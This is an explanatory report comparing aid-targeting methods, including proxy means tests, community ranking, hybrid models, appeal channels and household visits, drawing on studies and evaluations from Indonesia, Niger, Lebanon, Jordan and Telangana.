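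The check also overrode judgements that residents cared about. Before the experiment, surveyed residents had privately ranked one another from poorest to richest. On average, the final list's correlation with these rankings was 0.51 in PMT subvillages, 0.75 after a community ranking and 0.65 under the hybrid, so adding the formula removed roughly 40% of the meetings' advantage over the PMT in matching local opinion. The check did not make the list more accurate, since the correlation with consumption was 0.38 for the hybrid, 0.39 for the meetings alone and 0.45 for the PMT.

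Alatas and colleagues suggest reversing the sequence, so that the PMT draws up the list and the community then adds some very poor households. They did not test this arrangement, which is the one most like a human check on a model. They suggest it on the grounds that communities are better at finding the very poor, but the measured advantage is 1.3 percentage points with a standard error of 3.9, so the true advantage could easily be zero. In Bangladesh, the community meetings were, if anything, slightly worse at identifying the extreme poor.

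### Niger: larger payments, and a preference for the formula

Niger's government, with World Bank support, offered households 10,000 CFA francs (about $17) a month for two years, a total of more than $400, compared with $3 in Indonesia. In *Efficiency, Legitimacy, and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, Premand and Schnitzer (2021) randomly assigned 318 villages to three ways of choosing recipients. Private firms first surveyed every household in the participating villages, so all three methods started from a complete list.

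In each of 104 villages, an assembly chose three five-person committees: local leaders, women who were not leaders, and a mixed group of non-leaders. Each committee separately ranked all households by placing name cards on a red, yellow and green board, and the programme averaged the three rankings. In 105 villages, a PMT predicted average consumption. In the remaining 109, another formula predicted the food consumption score, which WFP and other agencies calculate from how often a household has eaten different kinds of food in the past week. This formula was meant to find families who run short of food in the lean season before the harvest, and it resembles the household economy analysis that many humanitarian agencies use.

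The PMT was the most accurate method when judged by consumption. Households it selected consumed 10–13% less per person than those selected by the other two methods, and their poverty rate was 5–8 percentage points higher. The methods did about equally well on other measures of welfare. But the test was unfair to the food-security formula because interviewers collected the baseline data after the lean season, when the hunger the formula was designed to predict had largely passed.

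In Niger, PMT selection was more accurate and was also associated with larger benefits. After the payments began, recipients' food stocks rose by 20% more in PMT villages than in committee villages, and the effect on poverty was 9% larger. The accuracy gap is therefore harder to dismiss than in Indonesia, where the researchers could only simulate the consequences.

Villagers' opinions in Niger also differed from those in Indonesia. A few months into the payments, interviewers asked some 1,250 people what they thought of the selection. Non-recipients in villages that used either formula were 9–14 percentage points more likely to want the same method again than non-recipients in villages that used committees. An earlier version of the paper, *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods* (Premand and Schnitzer, 2018), adds that all three methods had fairly high legitimacy and that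 recipients were much more content than non-recipients. Non-recipients leaned towards the formulas even though residents rated the committees' choices as slightly more accurate than the PMT's.

Premand and Schnitzer attribute this to committee members who tried to influence the outcome and to gaps in what members knew. Almost half of the respondents said that members tried to benefit themselves. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. In Niger, villagers watched 15 people decide who would receive two years of income, whereas in half of Indonesia's meetings the whole neighbourhood could argue about who would receive a day's wage. Indonesians had also just seen their national programme choose recipients badly with a PMT, and may have welcomed almost any alternative. Community selection can win an agency goodwill, but the agency can't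 count on that where the stakes are high and only a few people decide.

### Do local elites take the aid?

Alatas and colleagues tested for elite capture, in which leaders steer aid to themselves, their friends or their relatives. In half of the subvillages that held meetings, everyone was invited. In the other half, the subvillage head chose at most seven people to attend, usually including some such as teachers and religious leaders. If elites were capturing the aid, the smaller meetings should have produced more errors, but the error rates differed by less than half a percentage point.

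Community selection made leaders and their relatives about seven percentage points less likely to receive the money than the PMT did. Closed meetings seemed to reduce this gap but not reverse it. Residents may have thought that families with influential relatives could get help elsewhere, and they ranked such families as better off than others with the same consumption.

The result is reassuring about that experiment, but leaders had little reason to risk their reputation for $3, and the researchers warn that people might learn to manipulate the process over repeated rounds. In Niger, where more was at stake, Premand and Schnitzer found attempts at manipulation, but also found that averaging the committees' rankings reduced the damage. If the leaders' committee ranks a cousin tenth poorest and the other two rank him fortieth, his average rank is thirtieth, which may well put him outside the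 quota. Averaging also protects a poor family that one committee has misjudged. It doesn't help when all three committees share a bias, and it makes the ranking less accurate when only one committee knows the truth.

Research elsewhere is split on elite capture. Follett and Henderson (2022), in *A Hybrid Approach to Targeting Social Assistance*, list studies that found it in China, Ethiopia, India, Malawi and Tanzania, and others that found little or none in Indonesia, Zambia and the Indian state of West Bengal. Each programme therefore needs to test for capture, but the risk does not justify ruling out local selection everywhere.

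### How much neighbours know

The Indonesian data contain some evidence that neighbours know things the formula misses. Alatas and colleagues found that when two households had the same PMT rank but one was ten percentiles lower in consumption, neighbours privately ranked that household only about 1.3 percentiles lower. Neighbours' rankings followed the PMT rank nearly three times as closely, which suggests that neighbours, like the formula, judge mostly by visible things such as houses, vehicles and schooling.

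Residents of these small subvillages rarely had trouble recognising the households under discussion. When people at a meeting did not know a household or could not agree on it, the facilitator and some residents visited it. This happened in only two of 431 subvillages, and in one of them the unknown households were all boarders in a boarding house. In Niger's villages, by contrast, individual committees left out many poor households because members did not know enough about them, though averaging again made up for part of this. The respondents in Bangladesh also often did not know the neighbours they were asked about. Aiken and colleagues found that a PMT usually identifies low consumption more accurately than a community does, and they list Trachtman and colleagues (2022) and Sumarto and colleagues (2025) among the studies that agree.

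Fatigue may also make community rankings less accurate, since ranking 75 households takes at least 363 comparisons between pairs. The Indonesian facilitators drew the cards in random order, so Alatas and colleagues could test whether judgement got worse over the evening. The error rate was five to ten points lower for the first household than for those ranked in the second half. The meetings were slightly more accurate than the PMT at the start and clearly less accurate by the end. The estimate is imprecise, since in a simpler test the gap between the first and last households was 5.6 points and not quite statistically significant. In Niger, Premand and Schnitzer found only a slight decline for the last households. If fatigue is real, an agency would do better to ask a meeting about a short list of doubtful cases than about every household.

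Neighbours may also be better at identifying who will be poor in the future, but most comparisons would miss this because they use a single survey taken at the time of selection. Follett and Henderson cite work by Hillebrecht and colleagues in Burkina Faso in which a PMT was more accurate at first, but community choices became more accurate within a year because residents gave more weight to traits that predict future poverty. In Niger, the committees were also slightly better than the PMT at taking recent shocks into account.

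### Minorities, widows and disabled people

The Indonesian experiment found no sign that majorities used their vote to shut out minorities, which is a common fear. Meetings ranked ethnic minority households about five percentiles poorer than others with the same consumption, which made them more likely to receive money, and treated religious minorities much like everyone else. Holding meetings in the daytime raised women's share of attendance by ten percentage points but did not change the choice of recipients.

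These results concern how people ranked households that were already written on cards. The researchers had listed every household in a census beforehand, so people at a meeting could not forget a family. In a camp or a town with many new arrivals, agencies may have no such list, and a displaced family that nobody names would be left out before ranking begins.

The preference for widows was much clearer here than in Bangladesh. At the same level of consumption, villagers at the meetings ranked households headed by a widow 11 percentiles poorer than others, while the PMT made no such allowance. Under the hybrid, the check largely removed this allowance, reducing it to a statistically uncertain three percentiles.

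Alatas and colleagues interpret this as a different idea of poverty, one that considers what a household could earn and not only what it spends. Their evidence is stronger than that from Bangladesh because the meetings' rankings correlated more closely with people's assessments of their own poverty than the PMT's did (0.45 against 0.34). Still, private knowledge of hardship could explain part of the preference for widows, as it could in Bangladesh.

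Neighbours privately ranked households with a disabled member as poorer than their consumption implied, but the public meetings made no detectable allowance for them. The PMT, by contrast, placed them about eight percentiles lower. Agencies might therefore be unable to rely on meetings to include disabled people whom a formula has overlooked.

### Teaching the formula what neighbours value

Follett and Henderson propose another way of combining the two methods. Their five-step procedure uses the rankings from a sample of meetings to set the formula's weights, rather than using a formula to correct a meeting's results. Local judgement therefore informs the model before it scores anyone.

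1. A sample of communities ranks its households from most to least needy. A census records the same traits, such as roof material, schooling and livestock, for every household in the programme area.
2. The model assumes that each ranked household has a hidden score, *z* = *δ*₁*x*₁ + *δ*₂*x*₂ + … + *η*. The *x*'s are the household's traits, the *δ*'s are the weights that the model has to find, and *η* is random noise from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The lowest score belongs to the household that the community ranked neediest.
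3. The model looks for weights that make the communities' actual rankings likely. If one household's weighted traits add up to one point less than another's, for example, the model expects a community to rank it as needier about 76% of the time. The noise accounts for the rest.
4. To keep the weights from fitting the quirks of a few villages, the model starts from the belief that most traits matter little and a few may matter a lot. It updates this belief with Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a set of weights given the rankings is proportional to the probability of the rankings given those weights, multiplied by the initial belief. No simple formula gives the answer, so a computer draws thousands of plausible sets of weights and averages them.
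5. The model applies these weights to every household in the census, including those in villages that held no meeting. The lowest scores fill the quota.

An ordinary PMT works in almost the same way, but it fits its weights to measured consumption. The two sets of weights were quite different. In both Burkina Faso and Indonesia, communities treated a good roof as a sign of being better off, but in the PMT it slightly lowered predicted consumption once the other traits were accounted for. Communities also gave more weight to advanced schooling and cattle.

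Follett and Henderson tested the model on rankings it had not seen. The Burkinabé data come from 58 communities where three elected residents ranked everyone to choose the poorest fifth for cheaper health insurance. The Indonesian data come from the experiment described above. Each range in the table goes from the error rate with the smallest sample of training communities to the rate with the largest.

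| | Random choice | Model trained on rankings, predicting the community's choice | PMT, predicting low consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 80% | 53% to 41% | 65% to 57% |
| Indonesia | 70% | 36% to 26% | 40% to 30% |

In the middle column, an error is a household that the community chose and the model did not. Since both select the same number of households, each error is matched by a household that the model chose and the community did not. A 26% error rate therefore means that the model reproduced about three quarters of the community's choices, not that it found three quarters of the poor. If residents had left out a poor family, a model that also left it out would count as correct.

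Follett and Henderson write that their model beats the PMT on the PMT's own terms because its error rates are lower. But the error rates are for different tasks. Their model predicts the community's choice, while the PMT predicts consumption. Residents judge largely by what they can see, so their opinions may be easier to predict from visible traits than a family's spending, which surveys also measure imperfectly. In the fairer comparison, both models predict the community's choice. The PMT did worse at every sample size, which is unsurprising because it was not trained for that task. The paper does not report how many consumption-poor households the new model would reach. The PMT's error rates are also probably optimistic, since the government's PMT left out 52% of the poor in the Indonesian field experiment.

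Follett and Henderson try to correct for favouritism by including a variable for family ties to local leaders when fitting the weights, then setting its weight to zero when scoring households. In the Indonesian data this hardly changed the error rate and made it slightly worse at some sample sizes. But the error rate is measured against the community's own choices, so if a community had favoured leaders' relatives, removing that favouritism would count as extra error. Detecting the improvement would require independent evidence of need.

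When a village has several rankers, as in Niger, the model can also estimate how reliable each one is. It gives more weight to those whose rankings fit the overall pattern. When the researchers randomly shuffled one ranking from Burkina Faso, the model rated that ranker as unreliable. However, this method detects noise better than collusion, since rankers who favour the same families agree with one another.

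The approach appeals to agencies mainly because most villages need not hold a meeting. In Indonesia, the error rate levelled off at about 100 communities, or some 900 surveyed households. In Burkina Faso, with only five communities, adding consumption data from another survey cut the error rate by about seven points, and starting from the weights of an earlier round cut it by about 12. About 15 communities might then be enough to update the formula.

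The method can change which kinds of household rank as needy, so it addresses disputes over the definition of need. But in a village without a meeting, neighbours do not see the list, so they cannot correct errors caused by outdated records or by hardships that the census does not cover. Follett and Henderson tested the method only on data from past programmes, so it is unknown whether people would accept a list based on other villages' values.

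## Appeals by Syrian refugees in Lebanon

Village meetings rank every household before anyone receives money, whereas an appeal begins after a family learns it will get nothing. UNHCR and WFP opened an appeal channel for Syrian refugees in Lebanon in 2018, and it received 144,000 claims in one round in 2023–24. In the summer of 2026, the two agencies ran a cycle of cash assistance without the appeal channel.

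### The desk formula

The agencies used to send staff door to door to assess refugee families. *Evaluation of the UNHCR/WFP Joint Action for Multipurpose Cash Assistance in Lebanon* (O'Callaghan, Trembley et al., 2023) reports that this was costly and missed up to 30% of the refugee population. Since 2016 the agencies have instead used a proxy means test (PMT) that staff call the "desk formula". It predicts each family's spending per person from mostly demographic traits in UNHCR's registration files. For most of the period since 2016, the agencies updated its weights every year from a new survey of refugee families. They rank families by predicted spending, and those predicted to spend less than the cost of a basket of survival needs count as "severely vulnerable" and qualify for help.

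In 2018 the survival line was $2.90 per person a day, according to Smith (2019) in *Accountability to Affected Populations (AAP) Cash Assistance in Lebanon*. Many families below it received no monthly cash. UNHCR paid $175 a month to some 33,000 families and WFP ran a similar programme for about 23,000, but Smith found that the money covered less than a third of the severely vulnerable households. A family could therefore be left without monthly cash because the formula put it above the survival line, or because the budget was too small to cover every family below it.

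### What the first appeals could correct

According to UNHCR's *Outcome Monitoring Report* on the 2018–19 appeals, each family received a text message about its eligibility, and those who would get nothing could lodge a claim with the call centre or at a UNHCR reception centre. UNHCR collected 67,500 claims in September and October 2018. It screened them and admitted 2,740 families, about 4% of the number of claims. These families received cash for ten months from January 2019. UNHCR had reserved places for them, and they made up about 8% of its caseload. O'Callaghan and colleagues give higher totals, 3,000 families and some 90,000 complaints, perhaps because they include WFP's programme, which also had appeals.

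To succeed, a family had to meet three criteria:

- the desk formula already classed it as severely vulnerable;
- it received no cash or food aid, or had just lost it;
- it matched one of several profiles that selection usually missed and that put a family at extra risk.

The first criterion ruled out the families with the most serious scoring errors. With the survival line at $87 per person a month, suppose two families each live on $80 per person. The formula predicts $85 for one and $95 for the other, and the budget covers only families with predictions below $70. (All these numbers except the survival line are invented.) Both families match a profile and appeal. The family with the $85 prediction can get a place, but the family with the $95 prediction can't, because UNHCR would judge its appeal by the same incorrect score. The share of errors recognised is therefore zero for such families,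 however many of them appeal. An appeal could make up for a smaller error that moved a family up the ranking but left its prediction below the survival line.

O'Callaghan and colleagues conclude that the first round was a laborious way to readmit a few families who had been excluded because funding was short. They cite Smith's study, which argues that adding 3,000 families to the original list would have been cheaper and fairer, and say their own interviews support this. The two sources are not fully independent, since Smith was also on the evaluation team. But the criticism is fair to the extent that screening added no new evidence about who was poor. It added only the profile as a consideration, so the value of the appeals depended on which families the profiles brought in.

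### Whom the appeals brought in

In May 2019, interviewers visited 385 families from a random sample of those admitted on appeal. UNHCR compared these families with families that the formula had selected and with Syrian refugees in general.

| | Admitted on appeal | Selected by the formula | All Syrian refugees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average family size | 4.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| Female head of household | 36% | 26% | 18% |
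| Head of household over 60 | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| No working member | 56% | 36% | not reported |
| Average debt | $700 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The formula predicts spending per person, so it favours large families, as the PMT did in Bangladesh. O'Callaghan and colleagues report that past versions of the model missed too many small poor households, families with elderly members and poor families in cities.

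Spending is also a misleading sign of welfare when illness or debt drives it. Among the families admitted on appeal, those with an elderly person at risk spent $38 per person a month on health, compared with $12 among the others. When welfare is measured by total spending, this extra health spending makes a family look better off. Borrowing to buy food has a similar effect, according to the evaluation, because the family's consumption looks higher than it can afford.

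However, the table exaggerates how much the families that the formula left out differed from those it selected. Some of the difference comes from UNHCR's third criterion for screening claims, which admitted only families with profiles that selection usually missed, such as those with elderly people at risk or a disabled member.

The survey also can't show what the cash achieved, because UNHCR had no interviews with the same families from before the payments began. Families admitted on appeal were spending $115 per person a month, compared with $102 among families without this cash and $82 among families selected by the formula. The appeal families' higher spending could mean that the cash had worked very well or that they had never been as poor as the others, but it may also partly reflect their smaller size. The $175 payment comes to about $37 per person in a family of 4.7 and $21 in a family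 of 8.3, and this $16 difference equals about half of the gap between the two groups that received cash. Interviewers had also questioned the comparison groups in winter, when families spend more on heating.

A baseline would still not have revealed how many errors the channel left uncorrected, because the sample contained only families whose appeals had succeeded.

### Appealing without knowing the reason

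The text messages told families whether they would receive cash but not why. In February 2019 Smith held focus groups in the Bekaa valley with current and recent recipients of WFP's cash, who all said they did not know why the agencies had included or dropped them. UN staff kept the formula's variables secret because they feared families would make false claims or take extreme steps to qualify, such as having more children. O'Callaghan and colleagues doubt that secrecy is necessary, because UNHCR can scrutinise any attempt to change a registration file.

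As in Bangladesh, people who knew so little about the selection could hardly point out its mistakes. Families with no chance of success also had no reason not to appeal, which probably explains part of the contrast with Rwanda, where most refugees' appeals succeeded. Lebanon's 4% success rate is not evidence that its formula made fewer mistakes. Some of the people O'Callaghan and colleagues interviewed thought the process raised false hopes. The agencies did not tell unsuccessful claimants the outcome.

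Refugees also had difficulty reaching the call centre. Callers had to pay, because only government bodies in Lebanon could have toll-free lines. Smith's participants complained of waiting two or three minutes, although the call centre's data showed waits of 22 to 47 seconds. Most women and older people in the groups relied on someone else to make the call, which is worrying because the formula often missed households headed by older people. In another survey that Smith cites, 67% of those who had called about targeting considered the matter unresolved.

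### From individual appeals to household profiles

The agencies redesigned the appeals channel for the 2019–20 cycle. Working with Development Analytics, the firm that recalibrates the formula, they identified 18 household profiles that the formula tended to exclude. According to O'Callaghan and colleagues, a family matching one of these profiles could now qualify regardless of its poverty score, which removed the main flaw of the first round. The agencies also introduced an online form, which most claimants used in 2021. In the 2021–22 cycle, they also searched their files for families with the eight most severe profiles, whether or not those families had appealed. This helped people who did not know about the channel or could not use it.

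| Cycle | Claims | Families admitted | Admitted per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 67,500 | 2,740 | 4 |
| 2021–22 | 92,479 | 10,530 | 11 |
| 2023–24 | 144,000 | 12,869 | 9 |

The success rate of appeals was probably lower than 11 per 100, because the 10,530 families may include some that the agencies found without an appeal.

The redesign made the appeal more like a second formula, because staff only had to check whether a family matched a profile and no longer had to weigh its circumstances. This is a good way to correct predictable errors, such as the omission of small elderly households, and it leaves little room for favouritism. It does not help a family whose hardship fits no profile or whose file is wrong.

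Refugees' files could well have been wrong. One interviewee told the evaluators that only 58.1% of registration data was valid in 2022, meaning no more than two years old. UNHCR was then hiring extra staff to clear the backlog. Development Analytics had modelled the effect of old data and found no substantial risk to the formula's accuracy, but many other interviewees remained concerned. Both views can be right, because old data may hardly change average accuracy and still wrongly exclude a particular family. A reviewer who consults the same old file will repeat the mistake.

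Outsiders could not check how well the profiles worked, because the agencies did not share them with the evaluators and UNHCR's partners could not see the data behind the decisions. WFP field offices that had helped to identify excluded households were satisfied with the process, but their satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy.

The evaluation recommended using future appeals to find families whom the formula had wrongly scored above the survival line, and having partner organisations visit families when the information in a claim conflicted with the file. In their *Management Response Follow UP from WFP and UNHCR Country Offices* (2024), UNHCR and WFP agreed to the first recommendation and pointed out that UNHCR had moved the appeal profiles into the initial selection for 2023. Families with those profiles no longer had to file a claim and go without aid for two months. But selecting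 known types of household from the start does not identify individual families with wrong scores.

The agencies rejected the visits, arguing that they cost too much when the programme already covered so many families, and that the agencies had little capacity to verify claims, 70% of which came through the online form. The evaluators had themselves seen a fairness problem in visiting only the families that appeal, since those families get a personal assessment while everyone else has to accept a score.

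### The 2026 cycle without appeals

Money then became scarcer. UNHCR's *Operational update* (2025) reports that by August 2025 its Lebanon operation had only 26% of the funding it needed for the year. According to UNHCR, monthly cash still reached 182,601 Syrian households in 2025, or 84% of those considered vulnerable. But UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Lebanon* (2026) notes that 73% of refugee families could not meet their essential needs. WFP says the two agencies moved to six-month cycles that year to match the flow of funds. The cycle that began in June 2026 lasted only three months.

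WFP's *2026 Targeting Cycle* (2026) sets out the rules for June to August. The agencies selected families using a formula and gave priority to those in the areas worst hit by the recent conflict and those facing high protection risks, such as violence or exploitation. They announced the results on 18 June and offered no separate appeal. They explained that the cycle was short and vulnerable families far outnumbered the places, so they had used all available funds to select as many families as possible from the start. If more money arrived, they would consider more families by the same method.

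Families could still tell UNHCR about a birth, a death, a new address or a change in health. This might improve their chances in a later assessment, but it did not reopen the June decision.

The timetable supports the agencies. In earlier rounds families had four to eight weeks to submit claims, and the whole 2023–24 process ran from October to February. After an announcement on 18 June, even a four-week window would have closed in mid-July, leaving about six weeks to review the claims and pay the successful families. Holding back a place in June would also have denied cash to a family that was very likely in need. O'Callaghan and colleagues had already observed that when almost all refugees are below the survival line, families in the middle of the ranking hardly differ. Admitting one of them on appeal instead of another at the outset would do little good.

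The decision to keep no places in reserve is open to criticism because some mistakes come to light only after the selection. A reviewer who then finds a clear error has no place to offer, so no recognised error can lead to a changed decision unless new money arrives. Even new money might not correct the error, because the agencies planned to distribute it by the same method that had produced the error. The agencies' own 2024 brief recommends keeping a reserve.

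The 2026 rules may have made outdated addresses more harmful to refugees. When an agency gives priority to certain areas, a displaced family can be left out because its registered address is old. An interviewee had told O'Callaghan and colleagues that some refugees appeared to validate their cards or withdraw cash far from their registered address. No other source confirmed this, but war makes such mismatches more likely.

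An agency can also learn from appeals which people its formula tends to miss. The profiles that UNHCR now uses in its initial selection came partly from earlier appeal rounds. A cycle without claims does not provide this information, but asking people to file claims that cannot succeed would raise more false hopes.

How much aid a reserve delays or withholds depends mainly on how fast the agency decides appeals. Suppose an agency can pay 1,000 families for three months and holds back 50 places, worth 150 monthly payments. If it decides the appeals within one month, it can still pay out the whole reserve, though late, by paying 75 families for the remaining two months. If the appeals take three months, nobody receives the money during the cycle, and 50 families who could have had it from the start go without.

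Even a quick appeal is worth the delay only if it finds families who are clearly worse off than the next ones on the ranking. There was little reason to expect the 2018–19 criteria to do that. A small reserve for factual errors that staff can check quickly, such as a wrong address or an unrecorded death, would be more likely to fit into a three-month cycle than another round open to 144,000 claims.

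## Household visits in Jordan and Telangana

UNHCR and WFP turned down household visits in Lebanon as too expensive, but two governments have used them alongside automated decisions. Jordan's government visits applicants for a cash programme to verify their details. The Indian state of Telangana had to recheck families whose food ration cards it had cancelled. Both programmes provide government welfare, not humanitarian aid.

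### How Takaful selects households

Jordan's National Aid Fund (NAF), the government's social assistance agency, launched the Takaful programme in May 2019 with World Bank funding. The programme, now called the Unified Cash Transfer, pays families $56 to $192 a month. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes in detail how the programme selects families.

1. The head of a household fills in an online form. About 80% of the data comes from the National Unified Registry, which links the records of 37 government agencies on vehicles, businesses, jobs and pensions. The applicant adds the rest, such as informal income and living expenses.
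2. NAF removes households that fail the basic conditions. The applicant must be Jordanian, the head of household can't work for the public sector or the army, and the family must live below the official poverty line. Owning a car less than five years old, or a business worth 3,000 dinars ($4,231) or more, rules a family out automatically.
3. A formula modelled on the PMT estimates each remaining household's income and wealth from 57 indicators. They include family size, illness, housing, livestock, older cars, and electricity and water use. If the applicant has declared an income above the estimate, the formula uses the declared income.
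4. NAF enrols the poorest households first and continues until the places run out. It tells the others that they are "not among the poorest".

In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places.

NAF staff check the information used in the ranking by visiting the home, or asking the family to show it by video, and comparing what they see with the application. If they find, for example, that a family that reported living in a tent has an apartment, NAF corrects the registry and the formula ranks the household again. After the decision, people can appeal online, by phone or at a branch office.

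A visit can also fail because the visitor cannot find the home. One applicant said a NAF supervisor told him he was rejected for this reason. Another said his village had no house numbers, so he invented one for the form.

### What Human Rights Watch found

Human Rights Watch conducted 70 interviews between October 2021 and April 2023, 36 of them with people or families who had applied for Takaful. It also studied World Bank documents, questioned NAF, and analysed 395 posts and comments from two Facebook groups about the programme. These methods can show how the programme might exclude a needy family, but not how often that happens, because the interviewees were not a random sample and nobody measured their consumption. Many could only guess why they had been rejected by NAF, which keeps the full list of indicators and their weights secret. Human Rights Watch also opposes poverty targeting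 in principle and wants Jordan to pay benefits to everyone in broad groups such as children and older people.

Some of the wrong data came from the application form. Applicants, shop workers who helped people apply, and a NAF employee said that the website rejected any application with expenses above income. NAF officials in the capital, Amman, said instead that expenses could exceed income by about 20%. They had set the limit after an audit found many applicants who declared no income but high expenses. Under either version, a family living on credit or help from relatives could not report its finances truthfully. Ten applicants said they had raised their stated income or lowered their stated expenses to get the form accepted.

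Abdelhameed, a father of two who was among those affected, earned 250 dinars a month in a coffee shop and spent 460, or 84% more than he earned. To stay within the 20% margin, he could either declare expenses of at most 300 dinars or claim an income of about 383. He lowered the expenses he declared. Overstating income can directly harm an applicant, because the formula uses the declared figure whenever it is higher than its own estimate. A man who had lost his job as a pharmacist's assistant declared an income of 300 dinars, which he said was untrue, and may have moved himself down the list.

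Many people who needed to appeal may not have known how. In a 2020 survey by NAF and UNICEF, 67% of applicants did not know that Takaful had a helpline. NAF still received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022, and it attributed this number to tighter rules. It had 107 employees working on Takaful, so even if all of them handled only appeals, each would have had more than 900. NAF reported a response rate of 98%, but a response can simply repeat the rejection. One woman learned that NAF had upheld its decision, but not why. In its replies to Human Rights Watch, NAF did not say how many appeals succeeded or how many visits changed a family's rank, so the share of errors corrected is unknown.

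NAF answered that only the rules on newer cars and larger businesses can exclude a family on their own, and that about a quarter of recipients own a car. The World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective anti-poverty programmes. It added that information systems "are not substitutes" for contact between institutions and people. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the World Bank was also helping NAF refine the formula and expected to release an evaluation that July. These replies concern the programme as a whole and do not show whether it misjudged the interviewed families.

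Before the report appeared, NAF had stopped using the formula to set payment amounts because people complained that they were arbitrary and confusing. It still used the formula to choose recipients.

According to a World Bank fact sheet, NAF's monthly support reached 220,000 households in 2023, up from 97,000 in 2018. The Jordan Times later reported 235,000 families, with 15,000 more planned by the end of 2025. According to the World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024), the registry still ranks applicants by poverty, and in 2024 the government approved a plan to use it for five more services, including health insurance and energy support. A mistake in the registry could then deprive a family of several benefits at once, although correcting it could restore them all.

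### Can a visit correct a poor indicator?

Household visits work best when a household's record is wrong. A man in Burbaita, a very poor village in southern Jordan, said that government records still listed him as owning a car he had transferred to someone else 15 days earlier. A visitor could confirm the transfer and correct the record, and the formula would then rank him without the car.

Mariam, who lives in the same village, did have a car. Her family used it to fetch water and sometimes could not afford the diesel. They lost Takaful in 2022, and she blamed the car. A visitor would have confirmed that the record was right, but the formula would still have counted the car as a sign of wealth.

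The formula also treats high electricity use as a sign of a higher income, but a poor family may use more because its home is badly insulated or its appliances are old. Nearly everyone Human Rights Watch asked about electricity used 500 to 600 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with a national median of 300. Reading the meter again would not correct this error, because it would only confirm how much electricity the family used.

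More accurate data can make the selection worse. Some people in Burbaita had registered their cars in other people's names but still used them, and a community activist said six or seven were in his name. A careful visitor would add each car to the file of the family that used it. If having a car is a weak indicator of how poor a family is, this correction would push a needy household down the ranking.

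Visits also cannot correct the formula's rule that only Jordanian members count toward a household's size. Jordanian women usually cannot pass their citizenship to their husbands or children. Hiba, a Jordanian married to a Syrian, has three children. A visitor would meet a family of five, but the formula would still count only Hiba.

To correct for a poor indicator, NAF would have to change its weight for every household or let visitors overrule the score in individual cases. Visits could help with the weights if staff recorded not only whether a family has a car but also whether it runs and what the family uses it for. Analysts could then use measured consumption to test whether old cars in remote villages indicate wealth.

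Visitors have some influence beyond correcting a family's file. NAF told Human Rights Watch that it considers extra support when they find new evidence of how severe the family's poverty is, but it gave no figures for how often this happens.

Giving visitors more discretion would also bring new errors. Three families said NAF's staff had looked for stereotypical signs of poverty. One couple said their interviewer asked them during a video visit to point the camera at "something messy". A man said his interviewer had examined the furniture and would reject people whose furniture was good. A tidy home may be no better a guide to a family's income than an old car. Visitors would need to ask about things the formula misses, such as debts or the cost of medicine, and ask every family the same questions.

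### How Samagra Vedika matched families to cars

Telangana's system, Samagra Vedika, looks for evidence that a family breaks an eligibility rule. A food security card entitles a family to subsidised grain. To qualify, the family must earn less than 150,000 rupees ($1,823) a year in the countryside or 200,000 rupees ($2,431) in a city. It can't own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business such as a shop, and no member can have a regular job.

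Checking these rules means finding the same person in many databases. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation published with Al Jazeera, reports that Samagra Vedika combines as many as 30 of them. Posidex Technologies built it for the Hyderabad police in 2016, and the state tried it in the food scheme the same year. By 2018 the state was using it in most of its welfare schemes.

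Departments spell names differently and record different details, so a search for identical entries would miss many true matches. Samagra Vedika instead uses entity resolution, which Amnesty International (2024) explains in a technical paper. The details of the Telangana version are secret, but the general method has four steps.

1. The software cleans the records and groups those that look roughly alike, so that it doesn't have to compare every record with every other.
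2. It compares pairs within each group and gives each pair a score for how likely the two records are to describe the same person. Samagra Vedika appears to use names, addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names.
3. It treats pairs that score above a threshold as a match.
4. It joins the matching records into one profile. If the profile includes a car, the system marks the family as ineligible.

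A lower threshold identifies more car owners whose names are spelled in different ways, but it also treats more strangers with similar names as the same person. Amnesty International argues that a state that bought such a system to save money has a reason to prefer a low threshold, because it must show that it is finding ineligible people.

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, lost her rations because the system wrongly matched her husband, Syed Ali, who pulled a rickshaw, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. Unlike Mariam in Jordan, Bee's family had no car, so a single visit could have shown that the record was wrong.

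Outsiders have been unable to measure how often such mistakes occur. Amnesty International planned to test Posidex's general matching software with invented records, but access was too expensive. The state refused to release the source code and said the company had rights over it.

The number of cancelled cards does not measure Samagra Vedika's effect either. The state cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019 but began using the system only in 2016. The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana's poor of food rations amid lockdown* links the deletions to a search for duplicates after the state added Aadhaar (biometric identity) numbers to its ration database. Some families may therefore have lost their cards without a false match by Samagra Vedika.

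### The visits that were supposed to happen

Officials in Telangana had traditionally checked applicants through home visits and documents. The Pulitzer Center investigation found that physical verification remained compulsory after 2016, but that officials now had to look up the system's verdict before making their own decision. Accepting the verdict took less work than overriding it, which required reasons and evidence.

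Bee said that nobody had visited her. In The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*, officials across the three states studied said that they followed the algorithm because people hide their wealth, and that they rejected anyone it classified as rich. These interviews can't show how common the practice was, but they suggest that a compulsory visit did not guarantee an independent judgement.

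The older manual checks had serious weaknesses too. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in charge of information technology, defended Samagra Vedika by saying that in-person verification had been open to misuse and corruption. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Implementation of Aasara Pensions as a DBT Scheme*, an audit of a separate Telangana scheme, partly supports him. It examined 960 approved applications and found that officials had granted 312 of them, about a third, without a verification report. The state told the auditors that no mechanism linked the pension software to other departments' databases, so checking was largely manual. These checks let ineligible people receive pensions, a different error from the false matches that excluded eligible people from the food scheme.

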